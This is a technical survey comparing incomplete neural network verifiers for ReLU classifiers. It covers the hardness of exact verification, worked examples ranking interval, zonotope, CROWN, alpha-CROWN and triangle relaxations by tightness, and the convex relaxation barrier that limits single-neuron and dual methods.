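# Comparing the tightness and cost of incomplete neural network verifiers

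## The verification problem and the main families of bounds

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Most of the literature studies the robustness of classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered in a way that a person would not notice but that changes the predicted class. Attacks that search for adversarial examples can show that a network is not robust, but a failed attack does not prove that it is. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that several published defences looked successful until someone designed a new attack against them.

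A verifier tries to prove that a network satisfies a property, instead of searching for a counterexample. Exact proofs can take exponential time, so much of the field uses incomplete verifiers. These compute a guaranteed bound on the network's output, but the bound may be too loose to prove a property that is true.

### The margin

Verifiers are usually studied on feed-forward ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to get its pre-activation z. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to get its activation, a = max(z, 0). The last layer computes only weighted sums, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

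Take an input x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class k, and let B be the ball of radius ε around it. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, under which each coordinate may move by at most ε, so that B is a box. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel brighten or darken by a tenth of the full range. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state robustness as a minimization problem, one for each wrong class j:

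minimize fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x) over all x in B.

The minimum is the margin against class j. If the margin is positive for every wrong class, no input in the ball can change the prediction, so the network is robust at x₀. Because the last layer is a weighted sum, a verifier can subtract the weights of class j from those of class k and bound the difference between the two scores directly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that this improves on bounding the two scores separately. Separate bounds combine the lowest score for k with the highest score for j, even though these may belong to different inputs.

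### Sound, complete and incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is sound but can leave a question unsettled. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls the outcome "unknown" when the bounds are not tight enough to confirm the property.

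An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the true margin. If the bound is positive, so is the margin, and the proof is finished. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the ball may contain an adversarial example or the bound may be loose.

The distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp in practice, because a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some questions open, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, although its user can settle more of them by waiting longer. Claims of soundness usually assume exact arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that two research groups found complete verifiers that become unsound under floating-point rounding, and that an adversary can exploit the errors to fool the verifiers. They also distinguish probabilistic verifiers, which allow a small chance of a wrong certificate, from deterministic ones. The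 families described below are all deterministic.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU has two phases. It is inactive and outputs 0 when its input z is negative, and otherwise it is active and outputs z. Fixing the phase of every ReLU makes the network a linear function, and finding its worst input is then a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The difficulty is that n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ phase patterns.

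Katz and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on a network's input and output. Their proof translated 3-SAT, a hard problem about logical formulas, into this question. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had guessed an input and checked it, but they hadn't limited how many digits the input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of each ReLU and check the phases with a linear program. It follows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from choosing the phases and not from the continuous input.

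Restricting the shape of the network makes verification very little easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is also NP-complete for very deep networks with only four neurons per layer, even when the only input is a number between 0 and 1. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity is still open for two and three. These results all concern whether some input meets an output constraint, as in the search for a counterexample. Deciding whether every input satisfies the specification is coNP-complete for the same narrow networks.

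Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied the smallest perturbation that creates an adversarial example, measured by the sum of its absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of its size within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Bournez and colleagues add that even approximating a narrow network's minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. So a fast incomplete verifier cannot guarantee tightness of either kind on all networks. These are worst-case theorems, and they do not determine how loose a bound is on the networks people actually train.

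### Enclosing the true margin

When nobody can compute the margin, two cheaper calculations can still trap it between two numbers.

A relaxation gives a lower bound on the true margin. It replaces the set of values the network can produce with a larger set that is easy to minimize over. The larger set contains all of those values and some that the network cannot produce, so the minimum over it is equal to the true margin or lower.

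An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest difference between the two scores over the ball, since the difference at any input in the ball is at least that large. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for inputs where the difference is small. It starts somewhere in the ball, takes steps that reduce the difference, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. If PGD reaches a negative difference, it has found a counterexample, which disproves robustness over the ball. If it doesn't, a counterexample may still exist.

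Suppose a relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 and the best point that PGD finds has a difference of 0.5. The true margin then lies between −0.2 and 0.5, so the robustness of this input is unresolved. A better relaxation might raise the lower bound above zero, or a better attack might find a point with a difference below zero. The true robust accuracy on a test set is bounded in the same way. It is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust, and at most the accuracy under a PGD attack.

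A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) gives the exact value when the solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues describe each ReLU whose phase is uncertain with one extra variable δ, which may only be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, so the program describes the network exactly. Solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, and on many networks it provides a reference point only for the inputs on which the solver finishes.

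### Unstable neurons and intermediate bounds

In that program, l and u are lower and upper bounds on the neuron's pre-activation over the whole ball. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs 0. If l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In either case the neuron is stable, and a verifier can write it as a linear function with no loss. If l < 0 < u, the verifier cannot rule out either phase, and the neuron is unstable. A ReLU relaxation introduces error only at unstable neurons.

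Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends partly on how tight l and u are. A neuron whose pre-activation actually ranges from 0.1 to 2 is active throughout the ball, but a crude calculation that returns limits of −0.5 and 3 makes it look unstable. Tighter limits remove such cases and also shrink the relaxation of the neurons that remain unstable.

This is why most verifiers must bound the hidden layers before they can bound the output. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure as a recursion. The verifier treats a neuron in the first hidden layer as the output of a very short network and computes its l and u. With those limits it can relax the first layer and bound the second, and so on to the output. For the first layer under an ℓ∞ ball, interval arithmetic gives the exact limits because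 the input coordinates vary independently. The inputs to later layers don't, and loose limits in one layer also loosen the limits in the layers that follow. A practical network can have millions of neurons, each with two limits to compute, so verifiers often use a less computationally intensive method for these intermediate bounds than for the final one.

### The families of relaxations

The families differ mainly in how they replace a = max(z, 0) when z lies in [l, u] and l < 0 < u. They also differ in how much computation they need. Researchers have proven only part of their ranking by tightness and measured the rest in experiments. A single neuron with l = −1 and u = 3 illustrates the formulas.

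Interval methods keep only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For an unstable ReLU, they bound a by [0, u], here [0, 3], regardless of z. To find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum, they multiply each positive weight by the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the upper end, then add the results. Swapping the ends gives the largest possible value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) call this interval bound propagation (IBP) in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

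Zonotope methods keep a linear dependence on z. They place the activation between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

λz ≤ a ≤ λ(z − l).

For the example neuron, λ = 0.75, and a lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. At z = −1 the lower line is at −0.75, which no ReLU can output, because it has to be parallel to the upper line. Keeping the lines parallel preserves the zonotope shape, a polytope symmetric about its centre, from layer to layer. Several groups arrived at the same relaxation under different names. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) lists DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CAP and Neurify as equivalent.

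CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods that share one relaxation, keep the upper line, which is the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. They choose the lower line separately for each neuron, using a ≥ z if u ≥ |l| and a ≥ 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because it minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The example neuron gets a ≥ z. The verifier then applies back-substitution. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden activations and replaces each activation with its lower line where the weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input remains. The result is a linear function p·x + q that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is p·x₀ + q minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of p's entries.

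α-CROWN uses the same chord and the same back-substitution but leaves the lower line adjustable. The line is a ≥ αz, and any α between 0 and 1 is valid, since αz never rises above max(z, 0). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, give each unstable neuron its own α and improve the final bound by gradient steps. Every intermediate setting is sound, so the user can stop the optimization at any time and keep the best bound so far. The same slopes can also tighten the intermediate bounds.

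The triangle relaxation has no need to choose a lower line, because it imposes both at once:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the plane of z and a, these three constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The verifier applies these constraints to every unstable neuron, adds the linear equations that connect the layers, and solves the resulting system with a linear programming solver. Relaxing the MILP constraints so that δ can take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same triangle.

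Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link the activations of several neurons. Neurons in one layer share the same inputs, so their values are related, but relaxing each neuron separately loses most of that relationship. For example, if one neuron receives z and its neighbour receives −z, their activations a₁ and a₂ always satisfy a₁ − a₂ = z, but two separate triangle relaxations do not enforce this equation. Related methods consider several inputs of one neuron jointly. Li and colleagues note that the tightest joint description may need exponentially many linear constraints, so practical methods use small groups or select the constraints that seem most useful.

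Semidefinite programming (SDP) starts from a quadratic description of the ReLU. The equation a² = az forces a to be either 0 or z, and together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z it describes the ReLU exactly, without using l or u. The method then stacks the number 1, the inputs and all activations into a vector v and forms the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of every pair. Since z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, a² and az are both linear in the entries of P. The remaining difficulty is that P must have rank one, as any matrix of the form vvᵀ does. The relaxation replaces this requirement with the weaker one that P have no negative eigenvalue, which makes the problem convex.

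An incomplete verifier from any of these families can also be used inside a complete one through branch and bound. This method splits the problem into cases, such as z ≥ 0 and z < 0 for one unstable neuron, bounds each case separately, and splits again any case whose result is still "unknown". Once every neuron's phase is fixed in a case, a linear program solves that case exactly. The verifier α,β-CROWN runs α-CROWN first and starts splitting only if the resulting bounds are too loose.

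## What it means for one bound to be tighter than another

In the literature on these relaxations, "tighter" can mean four things. For a single neuron, it means that one pair of lines encloses a smaller area around the activation function than another pair. For a single instance (one network, one input and one ε), it means that one method computes a higher lower bound on the margin than another. Dominance, a much stronger claim, means that under stated conditions one method's bound is at least as tight as another's on every network and input set. The weakest claim about whole methods is that one does better on average over a test set, for example by certifying more images.

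If method A dominates method B, A proves everything that B proves, so a user who has the compute to run A never needs B. A smaller area or a tighter average bound does not guarantee this, and a smaller area does not even guarantee a tighter bound on a given instance.

### The inclusion rule

The basic tool for proving dominance is a comparison of sets. Let R and S be the sets of values that two relaxations allow for the inputs, pre-activations and activations of a network, and suppose that R lies inside S. Every point of R is then also a point of S, and no relaxation's minimum exceeds the true margin, so

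minimum over S ≤ minimum over R ≤ true margin.

The relaxation with the smaller set therefore gives a bound at least as tight as the other's. This rule also applies to back-substitution, although it does not construct such a set explicitly. Salman and colleagues treat it as a greedy way to solve the linear program in which each unstable neuron has one upper and one lower line.

The converse holds for closed convex sets. If R contains a point outside S, some hyperplane separates that point from S, so some linear function has a lower minimum over R than over S. So if neither of two such relaxations contains the other, each gives the better bound for some linear output.

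Comparing two ReLU relaxations neuron by neuron only makes sense if both use the same intermediate bounds l and u, because these bounds determine the shape of each relaxation. Suppose that z ranges over [−1, 2] and the output is z/2 − a, where a = ReLU(z). The true minimum is −1. The zonotope relaxation with the exact intermediate bounds gives a lower bound of −1. The triangle relaxation with the looser intermediate bounds [−3, 2] gives −1.5, even though the triangle always lies inside the zonotope's strip when both use the same intermediate bounds.

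The same thing happens with real verifiers. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) extends α-CROWN with constraints for the cases that branch and bound creates. Jovanović and colleagues note that it can certify more than the triangle relaxation on normally trained networks, even though the triangle is provably tighter. This happens because β-CROWN also optimizes the intermediate bounds in those comparisons, while the triangle program keeps them fixed. With the same fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN cannot produce a better final bound than the triangle.

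### Familiar rankings that are not dominance

Interval, zonotope and CROWN bounds do not dominate one another, although they are often listed in that order, from loosest to tightest. One neuron is enough to show this. In the table below, a = max(z, 0), and the true minimum of the output is 0 in every row. The last column gives the α-CROWN bound with the best slope.

| Output | Range of z | Interval | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
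| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | [−1, 2] | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | 0 (α = 0) |
| a | [−2, 1] | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 (α = 0) |
| a − z/2 | [−1, 1] | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 (α = 1/2) |
| a − z | [−1, 2] | −2 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 (α = 1) |

In the first row, u is larger than |l|, so CROWN uses the lower line a ≥ z, which reaches −1 at the left end. Interval arithmetic gives a ≥ 0, which is exact here, because a ReLU cannot be negative. In the last row, CROWN's line gives the exact bound, because a ≥ z means a − z ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic does not track the relation between a and z, so it combines a = 0 with z = 2.

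In the third row, the zonotope gives the tighter bound. Its lower line is a ≥ z/2, so a − z/2 can't be negative. CROWN chooses between the lower lines a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z by comparing u with |l|. Here u and |l| are equal, and published descriptions break the tie differently, but both choices give a lower bound of −1/2. The output is at least −z/2 with a ≥ 0 and at least z/2 with a ≥ z, and both expressions reach −1/2 within the range.

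An ordinary feed-forward network can have outputs that contain z itself. If z is at least −1, a second neuron with pre-activation z + 1 is always active, so it passes z + 1 to the next layer unchanged.

Interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which all the lines are horizontal (*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, 2023). A method that searched over all valid lines would therefore never do worse than intervals. Standard CROWN can, because it chooses lines by a fixed rule, which does not select the horizontal line in the first row.

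When neither of two methods always gives tighter bounds than the other, a verifier can run both and keep the better bounds. BaDNB, described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), does this for the intermediate bounds in each layer, using CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method, which uses the same relaxation as the zonotope. An earlier verifier, BaBSR, did the same with Wong and Kolter's method and intervals.

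*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) proves that back-substituting all the way to the input can give a looser bound, by any amount, than stopping at an earlier layer and using interval bounds there. In the first row, for example, a verifier that stops at a and uses its interval [0, 2] gets a lower bound of 0. If it takes one more step and replaces a with the zonotope's lower line, it gets −2/3. This gap grows in proportion to the output weight, so it can be arbitrarily large.

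### Shrinking the input can loosen CROWN's bound

Shrinking the input set can never lower the true minimum of the margin, but it can lower the lower bound that CROWN computes.

CROWN's lower bound can get looser when the input range shrinks. If a ReLU has input z in [l, u] = [−1.1, 1] and output a, then |l| is larger than u, so CROWN uses a ≥ 0 and the lower bound on a is 0. If the range shrinks to [−0.9, 1], u is larger than |l|, so CROWN uses a ≥ z and the lower bound falls to −0.9.

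In interval analysis, a method is inclusion isotonic if, whenever one input box lies inside another, its output interval also lies inside the other's. Interval arithmetic on neural networks has this property. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, show that CROWN lacks it with an example in which the lower bound is 0 on [−3, 2] but −1 on the smaller interval [−1, 2]. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* claims that CROWN's relaxation gets tighter as the input interval shrinks. This is reasonable as a general trend, but it fails for some nested intervals when the lower line follows CROWN's rule.

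Small changes to the weights can trigger the same switch. Jovanović and colleagues consider an input x in [−1, 1], a neuron with z = x + w, and the output a + 1. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN's bound is 1 when w ≤ 0 and equals w when w > 0, so it drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past 0.

This matters for branch and bound, because splitting a box is meant to tighten the bound on each part. It also limits the inclusion rule. We can replace "the same intermediate bounds" with "intermediate bounds at least as tight" only for relaxations that shrink whenever l and u move closer together. CROWN's relaxation can change shape instead, so tighter intermediate bounds can make its final bound worse.

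Optimizing the slopes solves the problem. For any fixed slope α between 0 and 1, the lower line αz doesn't move when [l, u] shrinks, and the chord above it moves down or stays put because the ReLU is convex. If the neuron becomes stable, its exact line lies inside the old relaxation. The relaxed set for each choice of slopes therefore never grows, so the best bound over all slopes cannot get worse. In the example, α = 0 is still available on [−0.9, 1] and gives 0.

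*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) adds that α-CROWN optimizes the slopes once for the output's lower bound and again for its upper bound. The upper bound needs its own slopes because it uses a neuron's lower line wherever that neuron's coefficient is negative. The guarantee applies to the best slopes, but gradient steps may stop before finding them. If the verifier starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it finds, its bound is still never looser than CROWN's with the same intermediate bounds.

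Always using a ≥ z for unstable neurons would also prevent the switch. Jovanović and colleagues tried this variant and found it slightly looser than CROWN in their measurements.

A fix that takes less computation is to intersect the linear bounds with interval bounds. Tang analyses an algorithm, IBP-Lin, that does this for the pre-activations of every layer it bounds linearly, so the extra computation never loosens a layer's bounds. On [−0.9, 1], the verifier would take the larger of −0.9 and 0, and the loss would disappear. But intersection only guarantees bounds at least as tight as the interval bounds. Suppose the output also contains a₂ − a₃, where a₂ and a₃ are identical, always active neurons with values between 0 and 10. Back-substitution cancels them exactly, whereas interval arithmetic gives their difference a lower bound of −10. CROWN's bound is then the larger of the two again,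 and it still falls from 0 to −0.9 when the range shrinks.

In branch and bound, a bound that holds on a whole box also holds on each of its parts, so the verifier can keep the whole box's bound whenever the bound it computes on a part is worse.

### Why a smaller area need not help

CROWN's rule minimizes area, and the area is easy to compute. Between l and u, the lower line αz and the ReLU enclose the area

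αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1, and CROWN picks whichever gives the smaller area. For z in [−1, 2], the area is 1/2 with CROWN's line, 1 with the zonotope's and 2 with the horizontal line. When the output is a, the three lines give lower bounds of −1, −2/3 and 0, so a smaller area gives a looser bound. When the output is a − z, the line with the smallest area gives the tightest bound.

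The area between the line and the ReLU reflects their average gap over the whole interval, but the bound depends only on the gap at the point where the relaxed output is lowest. The location of that point depends on the rest of the network.

Looseness also matters more at some neurons than at others. For relaxations with two parallel lines, such as the zonotope's, Tang bounds the difference between the relaxed minimum and the true one by a sum over the unstable neurons. Each neuron contributes the vertical distance between its lines, |l|u/(u − l), times the absolute value of its coefficient in back-substitution, so even a wide gap between the lines adds little to the sum when the coefficient is tiny.

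Tang also shows how strongly the weights affect the error, using a network with d neurons in every layer, no constant terms, and every weight equal to d⁻ᵖ. The relaxation is inexact only in the first layer. Each later layer multiplies that error by d¹⁻ᵖ, so it shrinks toward zero with depth if p is above 1 and grows without limit if p is below 1. But the network's outputs scale by the same factor, so the error relative to them does not change.

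Most of the experiments on this question use sigmoid networks. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped activation function, and a verifier has to choose both an upper and a lower line for it. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier chooses only the lower line, because the chord is the lowest valid upper line everywhere. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons. With the lines that minimize the area between them, the computed range of the difference between the two class scores is [−0.079, 6.073], and the proof fails. With tangents at the two ends of each neuron's interval, which enclose a larger area, the range is [0.177, 5.817], and the proof succeeds. A gradient search over valid lines gives [0.307, 5.693]. Its solution mixes the two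 kinds of line, so no single rule for individual neurons would have produced it.

They then compared three tools, VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks. For each network, they averaged the largest perturbation each tool could certify over 100 images. VeriNet had the best average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7, although each tool's designers had presented their approximation as tight. VeriNet's and DeepCert's results never differed by more than about 3 percent. The experiment is good evidence that neither is consistently better, but it does not show that the choice between them matters much. On the two networks they examined layer by layer, the tool with the better final result also tended to have tighter intermediate bounds.

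Zhang, Wu and colleagues propose judging all the lines in a network together. A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if, for every output, no other choice gives a larger lower bound or a smaller upper bound. This definition ensures that a tighter approximation can be used to prove at least as much, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one. Gradient search works well for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more, the lines in one layer determine the intervals of the next, and the optimization problem is no longer convex.

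There is a special case in which choosing the best lines neuron by neuron is enough. Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a line neuron-wise tightest if it does not overestimate the neuron's own output range and, among such lines, encloses the smallest area. They prove that these lines are also network-wise tightest under two conditions on the weights:

- in the first layer, the weights attached to any one input all have the same sign;
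- in all later layers, no weight is negative.

Under these conditions, every neuron reaches its minimum at the same corner of the input box, so lines that are exact at that corner remain exact when the verifier combines them. Interval arithmetic is exact on such ReLU networks for the same reason, and the first row of the table is the smallest example. The theorem does not apply to networks that mix positive and negative weights, as trained networks normally do. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) claims a more limited result for general networks, that neuron-wise tightest bounds stay tightest through one layer of propagation.

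Even for a single neuron, the best line depends on the interval used to compare them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *DualApp* that one upper line is clearly tighter than another if it is lower throughout the interval, but that lines that cross have no such order. They also point out that verifiers choose lines for an estimated interval that is usually too wide. Suppose a verifier computes the limits [−2, 3] for a ReLU whose pre-activation actually stays within [−2, 1]. CROWN's rule selects the lower bound a ≥ z, although a ≥ 0 encloses less area over the true range.

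DualApp addresses this by using sampling or gradient search to estimate a second, inner interval that underestimates the true range. It uses the inner interval to choose the lines and the outer one to keep them valid. On 84 networks with S-shaped activation functions, Wu and colleagues report that DualApp improves verification results by up to 71 percent over earlier tools. This shows that a rule based on area can choose poor lines because its interval is inaccurate.

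### Which pairs have a proof

Jovanović and colleagues write that only a few pairs of relaxations have a proven order of tightness, and that most others are ranked by experiment. Their example of a proven pair is hBox (also called the hybrid zonotope or symbolic intervals) and IBP.

hBox treats unstable neurons as IBP does. For stable neurons and weighted sums it keeps the exact equations and uses them in back-substitution. The proof compares the two methods layer by layer:

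- If a neuron is unstable, both allow 0 ≤ a ≤ u.
- If it is inactive, both set a = 0.
- If it is active, IBP allows any a between l and u, while hBox requires a = z. Since z lies between l and u, hBox allows a subset of what IBP allows.

hBox computes the weighted sums exactly, so they cannot enlarge its set either. The tighter limits it passes to later layers cannot enlarge the set, because its relaxation, unlike CROWN's, can only shrink when the limits tighten. By the inclusion rule, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies.

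hBox can be much tighter than IBP. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let two identical neurons have pre-activation x + 1, which ranges from 0 to 2. Their activations are always equal, so their difference is 0. hBox substitutes x + 1 for both and gets a lower bound of 0 on the difference, while IBP combines 0 for one neuron with 2 for the other and gets −2. Jovanović and colleagues call hBox "strictly tighter", but they prove only that it is at least as tight. The two methods give the same bound if a network has one hidden layer and all its neurons are unstable.

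The triangle relaxation is provably at least as tight as any other single-neuron method that uses the same intermediate bounds, but either it or a semidefinite relaxation can give the tighter bound, depending on the problem.

CROWN and the zonotope can be ranked only on average, but that ranking has been stable. Jovanović and colleagues counted how many test inputs each relaxation certified over a range of perturbation sizes, on eight networks trained either normally or against attacks. CROWN ranked above the zonotope and IBP ranked last on all eight. The order of other pairs varied between networks. A variant of CROWN that takes its intermediate bounds from IBP beat hBox on five networks and lost to it on the other three.

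## The proven order of single-neuron methods and its ceiling

The triangle relaxation is provably the tightest single-neuron method, so its linear program gives the best bound any such method can reach. This ceiling is known as the convex relaxation barrier. For some networks, even some with only two hidden neurons, the bound is too loose to prove a true property.

### A network with two hidden neurons

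Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

a₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), a₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), y = a₁ + a₂.

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. If the correct class has a constant score of 2.5 and the only other class has the score y, the margin is 2.5 − y.

The property is true. If both neurons are active, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and both are at most 2. If neither is active, y = 0. So the exact range of y is [0, 2], and the true margin is 0.5.

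The pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable and every method has to relax them. Interval arithmetic finds these ranges exactly, so every method starts from the tightest possible intermediate bounds.

Interval arithmetic puts each activation in [0, 2] and their sum in [0, 4].

The zonotope's slope is λ = 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2, so each activation lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, adding the two neurons' bounds gives x₁ ≤ y ≤ x₁ + 2, so y lies in [−1, 3].

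CROWN uses the same upper lines and gets the same upper bound, 3. For the lower lines, u equals |l|, the tie that published descriptions break differently. Choosing a ≥ 0 gives a lower bound of 0 on y, while choosing a ≥ z gives −2, the minimum of 2x₁.

The triangle's linear program includes both lower lines, so its lower bound is 0. Its upper constraints are the same two chords, which again give y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The program reaches 3 at, for example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it allows both activations to be 1.5 although their true value is 1.

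| Method | Range for y | Lower bound on the margin 2.5 − y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | [0, 4] | −1.5 |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | −0.5 |
| CROWN, with a ≥ 0 | [0, 3] | −0.5 |
| CROWN, with a ≥ z | [−2, 3] | −0.5 |
| Triangle linear program | [0, 3] | −0.5 |
| Exact | [0, 2] | 0.5 |

None of these methods proves the property. Optimizing the slopes, as α-CROWN does, cannot help because an upper bound on y uses only the upper lines, and the chord is already the lowest valid upper line. Tightening the intermediate bounds cannot help either, because they are already exact.

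The corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 shows where the loss comes from. There z₁ is 2, the end of its range, and the chord gives the correct value a₁ = 2. But z₂ is 0, the middle of its range, where the chord allows a₂ = 1 although the true value is 0. The triangle contains the point (z₂, a₂) = (0, 1) because that point lies halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2), which are both on the ReLU's graph. Neuron 2 reaches those two points only when z₁ = 0, but a relaxation of neuron 2 alone omits that restriction.

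### Which methods are the same computation

Salman and colleagues describe most single-neuron methods as special cases of one relaxed problem. This problem keeps the weighted sums as exact equations and replaces each neuron's activation function, over the neuron's limits [l, u], with a convex function below it and a concave function above it. The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below and the smallest concave function above, which for a ReLU form the triangle. The framework also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

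When no two outputs of a layer share an input, the single-neuron relaxations together give the exact convex hull of the layer over the box formed by the pre-activation limits. Relaxing each neuron separately therefore loses nothing if the pre-activations can be anywhere in that box. But they usually fill only part of it, so the relaxation can be optimal for one layer and still loose for the network.

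With one upper and one lower line per neuron, back-substitution needs no linear programming solver, and methods that use the same lines produce numerically identical bounds. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify form one such group, and CROWN and DeepPoly form another. Methods in the same group still differ as software. For example, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for floating-point rounding, and Neurify adds a branch-and-bound search.

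Wong and Kolter derived the same formulas from the dual of the linear program. Their bound takes one backward pass through the network, with a free slope α between 0 and 1 for every unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues show that setting α = u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin and that using CROWN's rule for α gives CROWN. Interval propagation also fits the scheme, because it is back-substitution that stops after one layer and continues from the resulting interval.

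The linear program is at least as tight as all of these methods because of the inclusion rule. Any lower line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, so every point of the triangle satisfies it.

*Fastened CROWN* (2019) proves that back-substitution usually loses no tightness by being greedy, that is, by picking the worst line for each neuron without considering the others. CROWN and a linear program give the same bound if they use the same single upper and lower lines, provided the verifier uses the same lines for a neuron whichever later neuron it is bounding. The paper calls this condition self-consistency.

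This holds because the greedy worst case is a point in the relaxed set. Its input is the worst corner of the input box, and in every layer each activation lies on the line that back-substitution used for it. The output at that point equals CROWN's bound, so the linear program's minimum cannot be higher. This works as long as every pre-activation stays within its limits, which self-consistency ensures. *Fastened CROWN* reports cases where the two bounds differ when self-consistency fails. With self-consistency, CROWN is looser than the triangle only because it has one lower line instead of two.

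### Dual methods have the same ceiling

Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. They drop the equations that connect the layers and add each equation's violation, times a multiplier, to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and the verifier searches for the ones that give the tightest bound. It can therefore stop at any time, whereas an unfinished solution of the original minimization is not a valid lower bound.

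In the running example, a dual method lets z₁ and z₂ take any values in [−2, 2], whatever the input is. With a price of 1/2 on each, it uses the equation (z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁ to get

y ≤ max(a₁ − z₁/2) + max(a₂ − z₂/2) + max x₁.

Each neuron's term reaches its maximum of 1 at both z = −2 and z = 2. The last term is also 1, so the bound is 3, and no other multipliers give a smaller one. This calculation uses the exact ReLU instead of the triangle but gives the same bound.

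Two theorems by Salman and colleagues show that this is no coincidence. Theorem 4.1 states that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value if the slopes of the bounding functions are bounded on [l, u]. Textbook proofs of such results usually rely on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, but neural networks can violate it. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but the verifier has the loose limits [−1, 1], the triangle has zero height at the only possible value. Salman and colleagues therefore prove the equality without Slater's condition.

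Theorem 4.2 shows that the dual of the exact problem, which Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018, has the same best bound as the tightest single-neuron relaxation. It had seemed that this dual should be strictly better, since it does not relax the activation functions. But its Lagrange multipliers split the problem into separate minimizations, each of a linear function of z and a over one neuron's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the convex hull of a ReLU's graph is the triangle. Together, the theorems mean that a better dual solver can reach the best single-neuron bound faster but cannot improve on it.

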